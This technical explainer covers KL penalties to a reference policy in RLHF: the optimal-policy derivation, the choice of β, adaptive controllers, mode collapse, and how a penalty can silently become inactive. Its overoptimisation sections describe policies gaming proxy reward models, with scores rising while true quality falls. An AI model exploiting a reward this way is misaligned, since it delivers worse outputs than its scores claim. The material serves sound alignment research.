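# KL-divergence penalties to a reference policy in RLHF: what they do, how they get switched off, and how to check that they act

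## How reinforcement learning tunes a language model, and what the reference policy is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model, after its initial training on large amounts of text, so that people prefer what it writes. The model produces answers, a scoring function rates them, and an optimiser changes the model's weights to make highly rated answers more probable. Because the scores only approximate quality, a model optimised heavily enough can produce text that scores well but reads badly. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a fixed earlier copy, called the reference policy. Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence) measures how far the probabilities have moved.

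In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a completion gives the probability of the whole completion. The model is a policy in the sense that it defines a probability distribution over completions, given a prompt. Programmers work with logarithms because sums of log-probabilities are easier to handle than products of very small numbers.

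### What comes before the reinforcement learning

The best-known example of the full procedure is InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three stages used to build it. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model was trained to predict those answers token by token.

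The second stage produced a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes adding a new output layer that yields one value to the supervised model, then training it on pairs of summaries in which a person had picked the better one. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)), where σ is the logistic function, so it falls as the preferred summary's score rises above the other's. Such a reward model is trained only on the kind of text in its training pairs, so its scores on very different text may mean little.

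Reinforcement learning was the third stage. OpenAI ran it on 31,000 prompts without human labels, and the reward model supplied the feedback.

For some tasks, a program can check the answer, for instance by comparing the final number in a math problem with the known solution. A reward based on such a check is called a verifiable reward. In *Lecture 10* of his post-training course, Nathan Lambert describes training on verifiable rewards as the same loop with a verification function in place of the reward model.

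### One training step

Suppose the policy receives a prompt and samples a completion of three tokens, to which it assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4. The software runs the same text through the reference policy, without sampling from it, and gets probabilities of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.1 for those tokens. Each token's log-ratio is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference. The three log-ratios here are 0.22, 0 and 1.39, which add up to 1.61. Since e^1.61 is about 5, the policy was five times as likely as the reference to write this completion.

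If the reward model gives the finished completion a score of 2.0 and the coefficient β is 0.1, the penalised reward is 2.0 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about 1.84.

Whether 1.84 is good depends on what the policy normally earns on this prompt. If three other completions of the same prompt earned penalised rewards averaging 1.0, the first one has an advantage of 0.84. The update then follows the policy gradient, whose general shape Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, gives as:

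change in weights ∝ advantage × gradient of log π(completion | prompt)

Here π is the policy. The gradient is the direction in weight space that makes the sampled completion more probable. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and a zero advantage leaves them unchanged. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward of the other samples, removes much of the noise without changing the expected gradient. A training run repeats this update over thousands of batches or more.

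The algorithms in common use differ mainly in how they compute the advantage and how they limit the size of an update. The three that matter most for the penalty are these:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an additional network, the value function, to predict the reward still to come at each token. Every token therefore gets its own advantage. PPO also clips large updates, and in RLHF it normally subtracts the KL estimate from the reward token by token.
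- REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) has no value function. It samples several completions per prompt and uses the average reward of the others as each one's baseline, which is the arithmetic in the example above, with the KL estimate summed over the completion before subtraction.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced, also compares completions of one prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, it keeps PPO's clipping, and its standard form adds the KL term to the loss and leaves the reward untouched.

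### KL divergence in its two directions

For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the definition is:

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over all outcomes x. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it is in nats if the logarithm is natural. Practitioners often say "KL distance", but Lambert points out in *Regularization* that it is not a true distance. One reason is that swapping P and Q changes the result.

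In this example, a prompt has three possible responses: a plain answer, a hedged answer and gibberish. The table gives their probabilities under a reference policy and under two policies that training might produce from it.

| | Plain | Hedged | Gibberish | KL(policy to reference) | KL(reference to policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
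| Policy B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 1.13 |

For policy A, the sum with the policy first is 0.50 × ln(0.50/0.60) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.39) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.01), which is −0.09 − 0.08 + 0.60 = 0.43. With the reference first, it is 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.50) + 0.39 × ln(0.39/0.30) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.20), or 0.18.

Policy A has started to write gibberish a fifth of the time, and policy B has almost stopped hedging. KL(policy || reference) is about the same for both, but KL(reference || policy) is six times as large for B as for A. They differ because KL(policy || reference) weights the logarithms by the policy's probabilities, while KL(reference || policy) weights them by the reference's. An outcome therefore adds a lot to KL(policy || reference) if the policy produces it often and the reference hardly ever would, but an outcome that the policy has abandoned adds almost nothing. For a policy that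 always gave the plain answer, KL(policy || reference) would be only 0.51 nats, while KL(reference || policy) would be infinite.

In this report, "reverse KL" always means KL(policy || reference), and "forward KL" means KL(reference || policy). Some papers swap the two terms. The letters in the formula can also change meaning, as in Lambert's chapter on regularisation, where P is first the model in training and later the target it trains towards. A reader can reliably tell the two directions apart by which model supplies the samples.

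RLHF normally penalises the reverse KL because it is an average over the policy's own samples. Training generates these anyway, so the only extra work is to score them with the reference. The log-ratio of 1.61 above is one sample's contribution to this average. A sample's contribution is negative when the reference gives it a higher probability than the policy does, but the full average is never negative. Supervised fine-tuning instead takes its samples from a fixed dataset, and Lambert shows that minimising its loss is the same as minimising the KL in the other direction, KL(data || policy).

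### The policy, the rollout policy and the reference policy

Each training step involves three sets of weights, which people mix up partly because they start out identical in most runs. The policy is the model being trained, and it changes with every gradient step. The rollout policy is the copy that generated the current batch of samples. It may be a few gradient steps behind the policy, or further behind when generation and training run on separate machines and new weights arrive late. The reference policy normally stays fixed. It is usually the supervised model that reinforcement learning started from, though Lambert notes that it can also be an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint.

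People sometimes also use "reference" for the "old" policy in PPO's formula, which is the rollout policy, and this adds to the confusion. Lambert does so in one passage of his chapter, putting the word in quotation marks, but warns in another that the log-probabilities in PPO's ratio are not necessarily those of the reference policy.

The distinction matters because PPO has a restraint of its own, and it is tempting to think that one restraint is enough. To take several gradient steps on one batch, PPO has to correct for the fact that the policy has moved since the batch was sampled. It does so with the ratio ρ = π(token) / π_old(token), where π_old is the rollout policy, and maximises

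min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the advantage and ε is often 0.2. Take a token with a positive advantage. Each step makes it more probable, until the ratio passes 1.2. Beyond that point the expression is flat and the token contributes no further gradient. A token with a negative advantage stops contributing once its ratio drops below 0.8. If the ratio has moved the wrong way, for example below 0.8 for a token with a positive advantage, the gradient remains and brings it back.

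All of this holds for one batch. The next batch comes from a newer rollout policy, so the ratio starts again at 1 and the policy may move just as far again. If a token's probability grew by a factor of 1.2 on each of 20 successive batches, the token would end up about 38 times as probable as at the start, and clipping would not have prevented any of the increases. The reference penalty would have taken every increase into account, because it is measured from a fixed point.

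Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step of a batch, because the policy and the rollout policy are still the same and every ratio equals 1. Many developers take only that one step per batch, and Lambert observes that PPO's own constraint then never applies and the KL penalty predominates. By his account, the Tülu 3 project took four PPO iterations per batch for its 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models and one for its 405-billion-parameter model, while the DAPO recipe takes sixteen gradient steps. Even with sixteen steps, clipping only slows the policy's change, so a developer who keeps clipping but removes the reference penalty is no longer using either to keep the policy near its starting point.

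### Where the penalty came from

The KL penalty is older than large language models. It comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward minus a penalty for diverging from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied this to tuning pretrained sequence models in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a recurrent network on data, froze one copy, and tuned another with reinforcement learning to maximise the expected reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence from the frozen copy. Dividing the reward by c has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying the KL term by c, so c plays the same role as β.

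Their paper also shows why a full KL term is better than just adding the frozen model's log-probability to the reward. With that addition alone, the best policy is deterministic and always picks the highest-valued token. Subtracting the policy's own log-probability as well turns the added term into a KL penalty, which rewards the policy for keeping some randomness. The experiments were on melodies and on text strings that encode molecules, although some accounts, including Lambert's, describe them as work on dialogue agents. Jaques applied related methods to dialogue later.

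Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, carried the method over to GPT-2 and to rewards learned from people, who chose the best of four continuations. Their penalised reward is the one in the worked example:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

In this formula ρ is the initial language model, not PPO's ratio. They gave three reasons for the term. It acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. The third reason was specific to their style tasks. The labellers judged only whether a continuation was, say, positive in tone, and the researchers relied on the KL term to keep it coherent and on topic. So in this early work the penalty was partly a statement of what they wanted, and partly a safeguard against a bad score. (They also varied β during some runs to hold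 the KL at a target.)

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues used the same formula to train models to summarise Reddit posts. Their reference was a model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries. The first two reasons remained, but the third did not. InstructGPT then applied the method to general instructions. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes InstructGPT's penalty as a per-token KL term, measured from the supervised model and meant to mitigate over-optimisation of the reward model, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure falls. Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and the method spread.

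### The objective

Averaged over prompts x from the training set D and completions y from the policy, the penalised reward becomes the standard objective of RLHF. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ KL( π(·|x) || π_ref(·|x) ) ]

The first term is the expected reward, whether from a reward model or from a verifier. The second is the reverse KL from the reference policy π_ref, averaged over prompts. The coefficient β sets how much extra reward a change in behaviour must bring to justify the divergence it adds. At β = 0.1, a change that adds one nat of divergence must raise the expected reward by at least 0.1 to be worth making. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, so the same β can be strict in one run and negligible in another. At β = 0 the second term vanishes, and the training objective does not depend on the reference policy.

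## What the penalty and its coefficient do to the best policy

For any β above zero, exactly one policy maximises the penalised objective, and a one-line formula gives it:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Under the best policy, π\*, the probability of each completion is its probability under the reference policy times exp(reward/β), divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all completions y, so it depends on the prompt, the reference, the rewards and β, but not on the policy in training. Lambert calls π\* the "reward-tilted reference". Perfect training would produce this policy, so it shows what a given β would do if nothing else went wrong.

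### Deriving the formula

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the result in a few steps. For a single prompt, which the notation can leave out, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Both sums are averages over the policy's completions, so they combine into one. Taking −β outside gives

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · [ log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β ]

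The last term in the bracket, r(y)/β, is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β). The whole bracket is therefore a single logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ] )

This is almost a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the denominators add up to Z instead of 1, so they do not form a probability distribution. Writing each denominator as Z · π\*(y) and moving log Z out of the sum removes the obstacle:

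J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π || π\*)

The term β · log Z is the same for every policy, so maximising the objective is the same as minimising KL(π || π\*), the reverse KL from the policy to π\*. This KL is zero when the policy equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the unique optimum. It measures how far the policy still is from the optimum, whereas the penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the reference.

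GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the gradients also match: the gradient of J is −β times the gradient of KL(π || π\*). In practice, this holds only if the software computes the gradient of the penalty correctly. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found open-source projects that do not.

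*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, derives the optimum a second way. It sets the derivative of the objective to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities adding up to 1. This shows that each completion's log-ratio equals r/β plus a constant. The optimum is therefore recognisable by its penalised reward, r − β · log-ratio, which is the same for every completion of a prompt. Every advantage is then zero, and the expected policy gradient vanishes.

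### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible completions: a bare answer, an answer with a reason, and a fully worked solution. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

At β = 1 the multipliers are e⁰ = 1, e¹ = 2.72 and e² = 7.39. The products are 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, which add up to Z = 1.75. Dividing by Z gives 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. The table shows the results for other values of β.

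| β | Bare | Reasoned | Worked | Expected reward | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.00000003 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 | 2.00 | 2.99 |

At β = 1 the optimum scores 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56 on the penalised objective, and the unchanged reference scores 0.35. A policy that always wrote the worked solution would score 2 − log(1/0.05) ≈ −1, because the penalty of about 3 exceeds the reward of 2. The equal-reward property also holds at the optimum. After the penalty, the worked solution scores 2 − log(0.21/0.05) = 0.56 and the bare answer scores 0 − log(0.40/0.70) = 0.56.

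As β grows, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every completion, so the optimal policy approaches the reference. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy concentrates its probability on the completion with the highest reward. Completions that tie for the highest reward share the probability in the proportions the reference gave them.

When β is exactly 0, the formula no longer applies, and any policy that produces only top-scoring completions is optimal, including one that gives the same completion every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this "distribution collapse" in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They stress that neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent it, because the unpenalised objective does not reward variety.

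For any positive β, a completion with zero probability under the reference also has zero probability under π\*, because any multiple of zero is zero. Language models rarely assign a token exactly zero probability, but *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the probabilities of whole sequences can be astronomically small. A 200-token completion whose tokens each have probability 0.1 has probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. At β = 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies that by about 22,000, which leaves it negligible. At β = 0.001, the multiplier is e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴, and in theory the completion could dominate the optimum. In practice, the policy would first have to sample it, which will not happen unless training on other completions raises its probability.

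Ziegler and colleagues measured how close training gets to the optimal policy π\*. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with a sentiment classifier as a fully known reward function. To estimate the optimal policy's reward, they sampled many continuations from the reference and reweighted them by exp(r/β). They then compared this estimate with PPO's reward at the same KL. After 2 million continuations there was still a significant gap, though longer training closed most of it. A finished model may therefore differ from π\* simply because training stopped early.

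### Reading the optimum as a Bayesian update

The formula for π\* has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which the probability of a hypothesis after seeing evidence is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of the evidence. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and π\* as the posterior. On this reading, RLHF updates the reference policy's distribution over text, with the reward as evidence.

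Their appendix makes the comparison exact by defining a yes-or-no event, "optimality", whose probability given a text is exp(r). Since a probability cannot exceed 1, rewards must be zero or negative. Bounded rewards can be shifted to meet this condition, because subtracting the same constant from all of them leaves the optimum unchanged. Subtracting 2 in the worked example gives rewards of −2, −1 and 0 and likelihoods of 0.14, 0.37 and 1. Bayes' rule then turns the prior of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 into 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21, as before.

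Korbak and colleagues consider a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, the optimal policy is the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Sampling from the reference and keeping each text with probability equal to its chance of being inoffensive would give the same distribution without any training.

Dividing the reward by β raises the likelihood to the power 1/β, so β = 0.1 has the same effect as ten independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as the reward at β = 1. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) interprets a stronger penalty as less trust in the reward, and therefore a more modest update, with no penalty amounting to treating the reward as absolute truth.

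The Bayesian reading also separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. A model can be bad because π\* was a poor target or because training did not get close to it. Removing the penalty, or accidentally disabling it, changes the target, so more or better optimisation brings the policy closer to the wrong distribution.

The reading is less helpful as a guide to actual runs. Korbak and colleagues admit that it offers little guidance on choosing hyperparameters and does not yet explain why the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The formula partly explains this pattern, because when π\* is close to the reference, its gain in expected reward is approximately σ · √(2 · KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference. In the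 β = 10 row of the table, σ is 0.57 and both the approximation and the exact gain come to 0.034. The assistant paper likewise suggests that the pattern arose because the policy changed only slightly during most of training. However, neither argument shows that a policy in mid-training follows the curve of optima.

### When the optimum itself lacks variety

Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, the loss of all but one or a few kinds of output. If the reference policy gives every action a positive probability, the optimal policy does too, so it cannot become deterministic. The math is correct, but the guarantee is weak because a positive probability can be tiny. In the β = 0.1 row above, the bare answer has a probability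 of about 3 in 100 million, so users would almost never see it.

GX-Chen and colleagues use a stricter and more practical criterion. They call a distribution multimodal if all the high-reward completions have a high probability, and they ask whether π\* meets that standard. Dividing the formula for one completion by the formula for another cancels Z and leaves

log( π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

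If two completions are equally likely under the reference policy, the ratio of their probabilities under the optimal policy depends only on their difference in reward divided by β. With β = 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward completion e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely. A reward model will almost always give two good answers slightly different scores, so at such a low β the optimal policy strongly favors whichever scored higher.

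Verifiable rewards avoid that problem because every correct answer gets 1, but equal rewards create another. They make the second term zero, so two correct completions keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference, whatever β is. If one valid proof is a hundred times as likely as another under the reference, it is also a hundred times as likely under the optimal policy.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which completion is more likely under the best policy. The two are equally likely when β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in log-probability under the reference. In the worked example, the reasoned answer becomes more likely than the bare one when β falls below 0.97, and the worked solution becomes more likely than the reasoned answer below 0.62. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the rule on a toy problem with two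 high-reward regions. They predicted that the preferred region would change at β ≈ 0.132, and it changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

The title of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is stronger than the paper's theorem. The optimal policy collapses when β is low and rewards vary, or, at any β, when rewards are equal and the reference strongly favours one of the good answers. If the reference already spreads its probability evenly over equally rewarded answers, so does the optimal policy. The version presented at ICLR 2026 claims only that common settings "tend to" specify a concentrated target.

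In their simplest language-model experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2 at random and gave a reward of 1 for either number. Across several values of β and several seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. This is more collapse than the formula predicts, because with equal rewards the optimal policy keeps the base model's proportions. The penalty was probably too weak to correct chance drift. If the base model had chosen 1 four times out of five, moving to 1 every time would add only 0.22 nats of KL divergence, a penalty of about 0.0002 at β = 0.001. The experiment is therefore good evidence that runs with a small penalty lose variety, but weaker evidence that the optimal policy is the reason.

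Penalising the forward KL instead of the reverse KL changes the best policy, but answers with equal rewards still keep the reference's ratios. The switch may seem a natural remedy because textbooks describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and forward KL as "mass-covering". GX-Chen and colleagues reply that those descriptions apply when the model is too simple to match its target, as when a single bell curve has to fit two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to match both. With a forward KL penalty, the optimum is β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the worked example at β = 1, the probabilities are about 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44. The worked solution gets twice the share it had under the reverse KL penalty, and the reasoned answer gets less.

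The paper's solution, mode anchored reward augmentation, changes the rewards. It picks a good completion that is likely under the reference policy as an anchor, then gives every other completion above a quality threshold just enough extra reward to be as probable as the anchor under the optimal policy. With this change, many runs on the number task produced 1 and 2 almost equally often. On open-ended chat prompts, the method beat GRPO and RLOO on a second reward model and on most measures of diversity, though some differences were within about one standard error. However, the method cancels the reference policy's preferences among completions above the threshold, so the penalty no longer counts against a strange completion that the reward wrongly scores above it.

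*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse and that the KL term only opposes it. This fits the formula when rewards are unequal, because the reward term grows as β shrinks. It fits less well for equally rewarded answers, because expected reward is the same however the policy divides its probability among them, and the KL term is what makes the reference's proportions optimal.

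### What a given β means

Rewards enter the formula only as r/β, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by ten.

Penalties from different papers can't be ranked by strength from their coefficients alone, because a penalty's effect also depends on the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the reference, and used β = 0.1 for summarizing news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues got the best human ratings at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor ones at both 0 and 2. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) tried 5, 50 and 500, because its reward, a negative mean squared error, had a large magnitude. Even at 500, the model improved on its baseline.

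A better way to judge a value of β is to multiply it by the KL the run is likely to reach and compare the product with the differences in reward. If β is 0.001, the reward for a correct answer is 1, and the policy's completions have diverged from the reference by 20 nats, the penalty is 0.02, or 2% of the reward. With β = 0.1, the same divergence gives a penalty of 2, twice the reward for a correct answer.

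Twenty nats is also far more than the optimal policy normally diverges under such a reward. If the reference answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the optimum under a 0-or-1 reward never diverges from the reference by more than log(1/p), however small β is. For p = 0.2 the limit is 1.6 nats. A policy at 20 nats on that prompt is at least 18 nats past the optimum, because of noise or side effects of training on other prompts. At β = 0.001 the penalty on those 18 nats is about 0.018, so it does very little to reverse the extra divergence.

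The calculation also depends on whether the software sums or averages the tokens' log-ratios. Lambert's example code sums them over the whole completion, as the objective requires, but some implementations average them. If the sum is 20 nats over 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.02 nats per token, so at β = 0.001 averaging reduces the penalty from 0.02 to 0.00002. Restoring the original strength would mean multiplying β by the number of tokens, which varies between completions. Averaging also lets a policy reduce its penalty by padding a completion with text to which the reference assigns high probability. Advantage normalisation, such as GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, can also change the balance between reward and penalty.

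### Fixed and adaptive coefficients

With a fixed β, the developer sets a price per nat and the KL ends up wherever training takes it. Ziegler and colleagues found that this made runs hard to compare, because models trained with the same β and different random seeds sometimes finished with quite different KLs. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β:

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

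new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

β rises when the KL is above the target and falls when the KL is below it. The target was 6 nats for descriptive continuations and 10 for positive ones. Each continuation was 24 tokens long, so the targets equal about 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token.

The idea of adjusting β during training came from the original version of PPO. Lambert notes that one variant doubled or halved β to keep the divergence near a target. That variant measured divergence from the rollout policy, while Ziegler and colleagues measured it from the fixed reference and adjusted β much more gently. They clipped the error at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.1, so β could change by at most 2% per update.

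But these small changes compound. While the KL is at least 20% below the target, each update multiplies β by 0.98, so β halves after 34 updates and falls to a thousandth of its starting value after about 340. The main experiments used 2 million episodes, or about 1,950 batches for the style tasks, which had a batch size of 1,024. With one update per batch, β could fall a thousandfold in less than a fifth of a run.

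Some decline in β is normal, because the policy starts out identical to the reference, so the KL starts at zero. If the KL takes 200 updates to come within 20% of the target, β falls from 0.1 to below 0.002 in that time. If the KL then rises above the target, β can grow by only 2% per update and needs about 200 more updates to return to 0.1.

A target that the policy never reaches is a more serious problem. For the prompt above that the reference answers correctly one time in five, the optimum diverges by at most 1.6 nats, even when β is tiny. If most prompts are like that and the target is 6 nats, a well-behaved policy stays below the target for the whole run while β shrinks towards zero. The same happens if the developer sets the target in nats per completion but the software reports nats per token. In both cases the logged KL is low, which looks reassuring, but the penalty has almost disappeared.

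*Pixelis* (2026), a visual reasoning project, guards against this with a floor on β. Its controller targets a KL of 0.15 nats per token and keeps β between 0.001 and 100. It responds to the current error, the accumulated past error and the rate of change, so it can adjust β much faster than the 2019 design. If the KL stays at zero long enough, a single update can reduce β by almost 30%, until β reaches the floor. Whether a β of 0.001 restrains the policy depends on the scale of the rewards.

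Controllers can also make the penalty too strong. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports PPO runs with an adaptive coefficient that started at 0.05. Partway through training, the reward began to fall because the policy had moved far from the reference and the KL term had grown to dominate the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward at a much higher KL.

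According to Lambert, most developers have since gone back to a small fixed β, and many recipes for training reasoning models use no penalty. The maintainers of TRL, a widely used open-source training library, removed its adaptive controller when they rewrote the code. Open-instruct, the training code behind the Tülu models, uses a fixed β of 0.05.

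## What the penalty prevents, and where it fails

Keeping a policy near its reference limits the reward it can get, so it makes sense only if quality suffers when the policy moves too far. In their 2020 summarisation work, Stiennon and colleagues found that people liked the summaries better as the policy first moved away from the reference, but liked them less as it moved further. The reward model's scores kept rising even as the summaries got worse.

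### How quality rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a second reward model instead of human judges, because asking people to judge every stage of dozens of runs would cost too much. This "gold" model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and the researchers treated its scores as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy with PPO, mostly at β = 0, and recorded the proxy and gold scores as the KL from the starting policy grew.

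The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of KL(policy || reference), this formula fits the gain in the gold score:

gain = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked at a larger KL and reached a higher value. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size had little effect on where the peak occurred, with a 6-billion-parameter policy peaking at almost the same KL as the 1.2-billion-parameter one.

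The slope of the curve is zero at log d = a/b − 1, which is the peak. If x is d divided by its value at the peak, the gain as a share of the best possible gain is x · (1 − log x), whatever a and b are. A run that stops at a quarter of the peak KL therefore still gets 85% of the best gain. At four times the peak KL it gets 61%, and at about 7.4 times it is back where it started. Stopping too early is cheaper than stopping too late by the same factor, at least where the formula holds. (It fails very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite.)

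Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Its gain follows d · (a − b · d), where d is the square root of the KL and a and b are fitted constants. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, so a KL that is safe for one method may be too much or too little for another.

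Part of the proxy's error is ordinary noise. If true quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of any gain in the proxy score is noise, so quality improves more slowly than the score but does not fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if the longer answer was always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps. The KL penalty targets this kind of error, because answers unlike the training data are usually ones the reference policy would rarely write.

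Later work found the same curve in direct alignment algorithms, which train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model and have a KL constraint built into their objective. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) measured the quality of the trained policies by how often GPT-4 preferred their output. The formula for PPO fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

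Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the safe KL depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that a policy with a KL of K and M comparisons can gain at most

σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

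where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term in the minimum gives σ · √(2K), the square-root pattern from the previous section. The second is a limit set by the data. Once K passes it, further divergence cannot add true quality and may reduce it, so the KL budget should grow roughly with log M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data supports only about twice the divergence.

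The test of the rule used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment shows that returns to data are logarithmic or close to it, but it can't determine the exact form for that proxy. Reweighting samples from the reference policy to simulate the optimal policy under a KL penalty gave similar results. The experiment did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, and because PPO uses KL so differently from best-of-n, its KL budgets in nats should not be copied into a PPO run.

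### Is the penalty just early stopping?

Gao and colleagues ran one experiment on the penalty itself, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. They varied β, plotted the gold score against KL, and found that the curves coincided. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a smaller KL, but its gold score there was no better than an unpenalised run's at the same KL. Its proxy score was higher, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores. They concluded that the penalty's effect on true quality was like that of stopping early, but cautioned that the result might be sensitive to hyperparameters.

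Early stopping is a weaker argument against the penalty than it sounds, because it depends on someone knowing when to stop, and outside experiments that use a gold score, there is no such score to consult. A penalty with a reasonable β stops the policy's drift without anyone monitoring the run. If the penalty is inactive, the run continues past the peak in true quality while the proxy score keeps improving.

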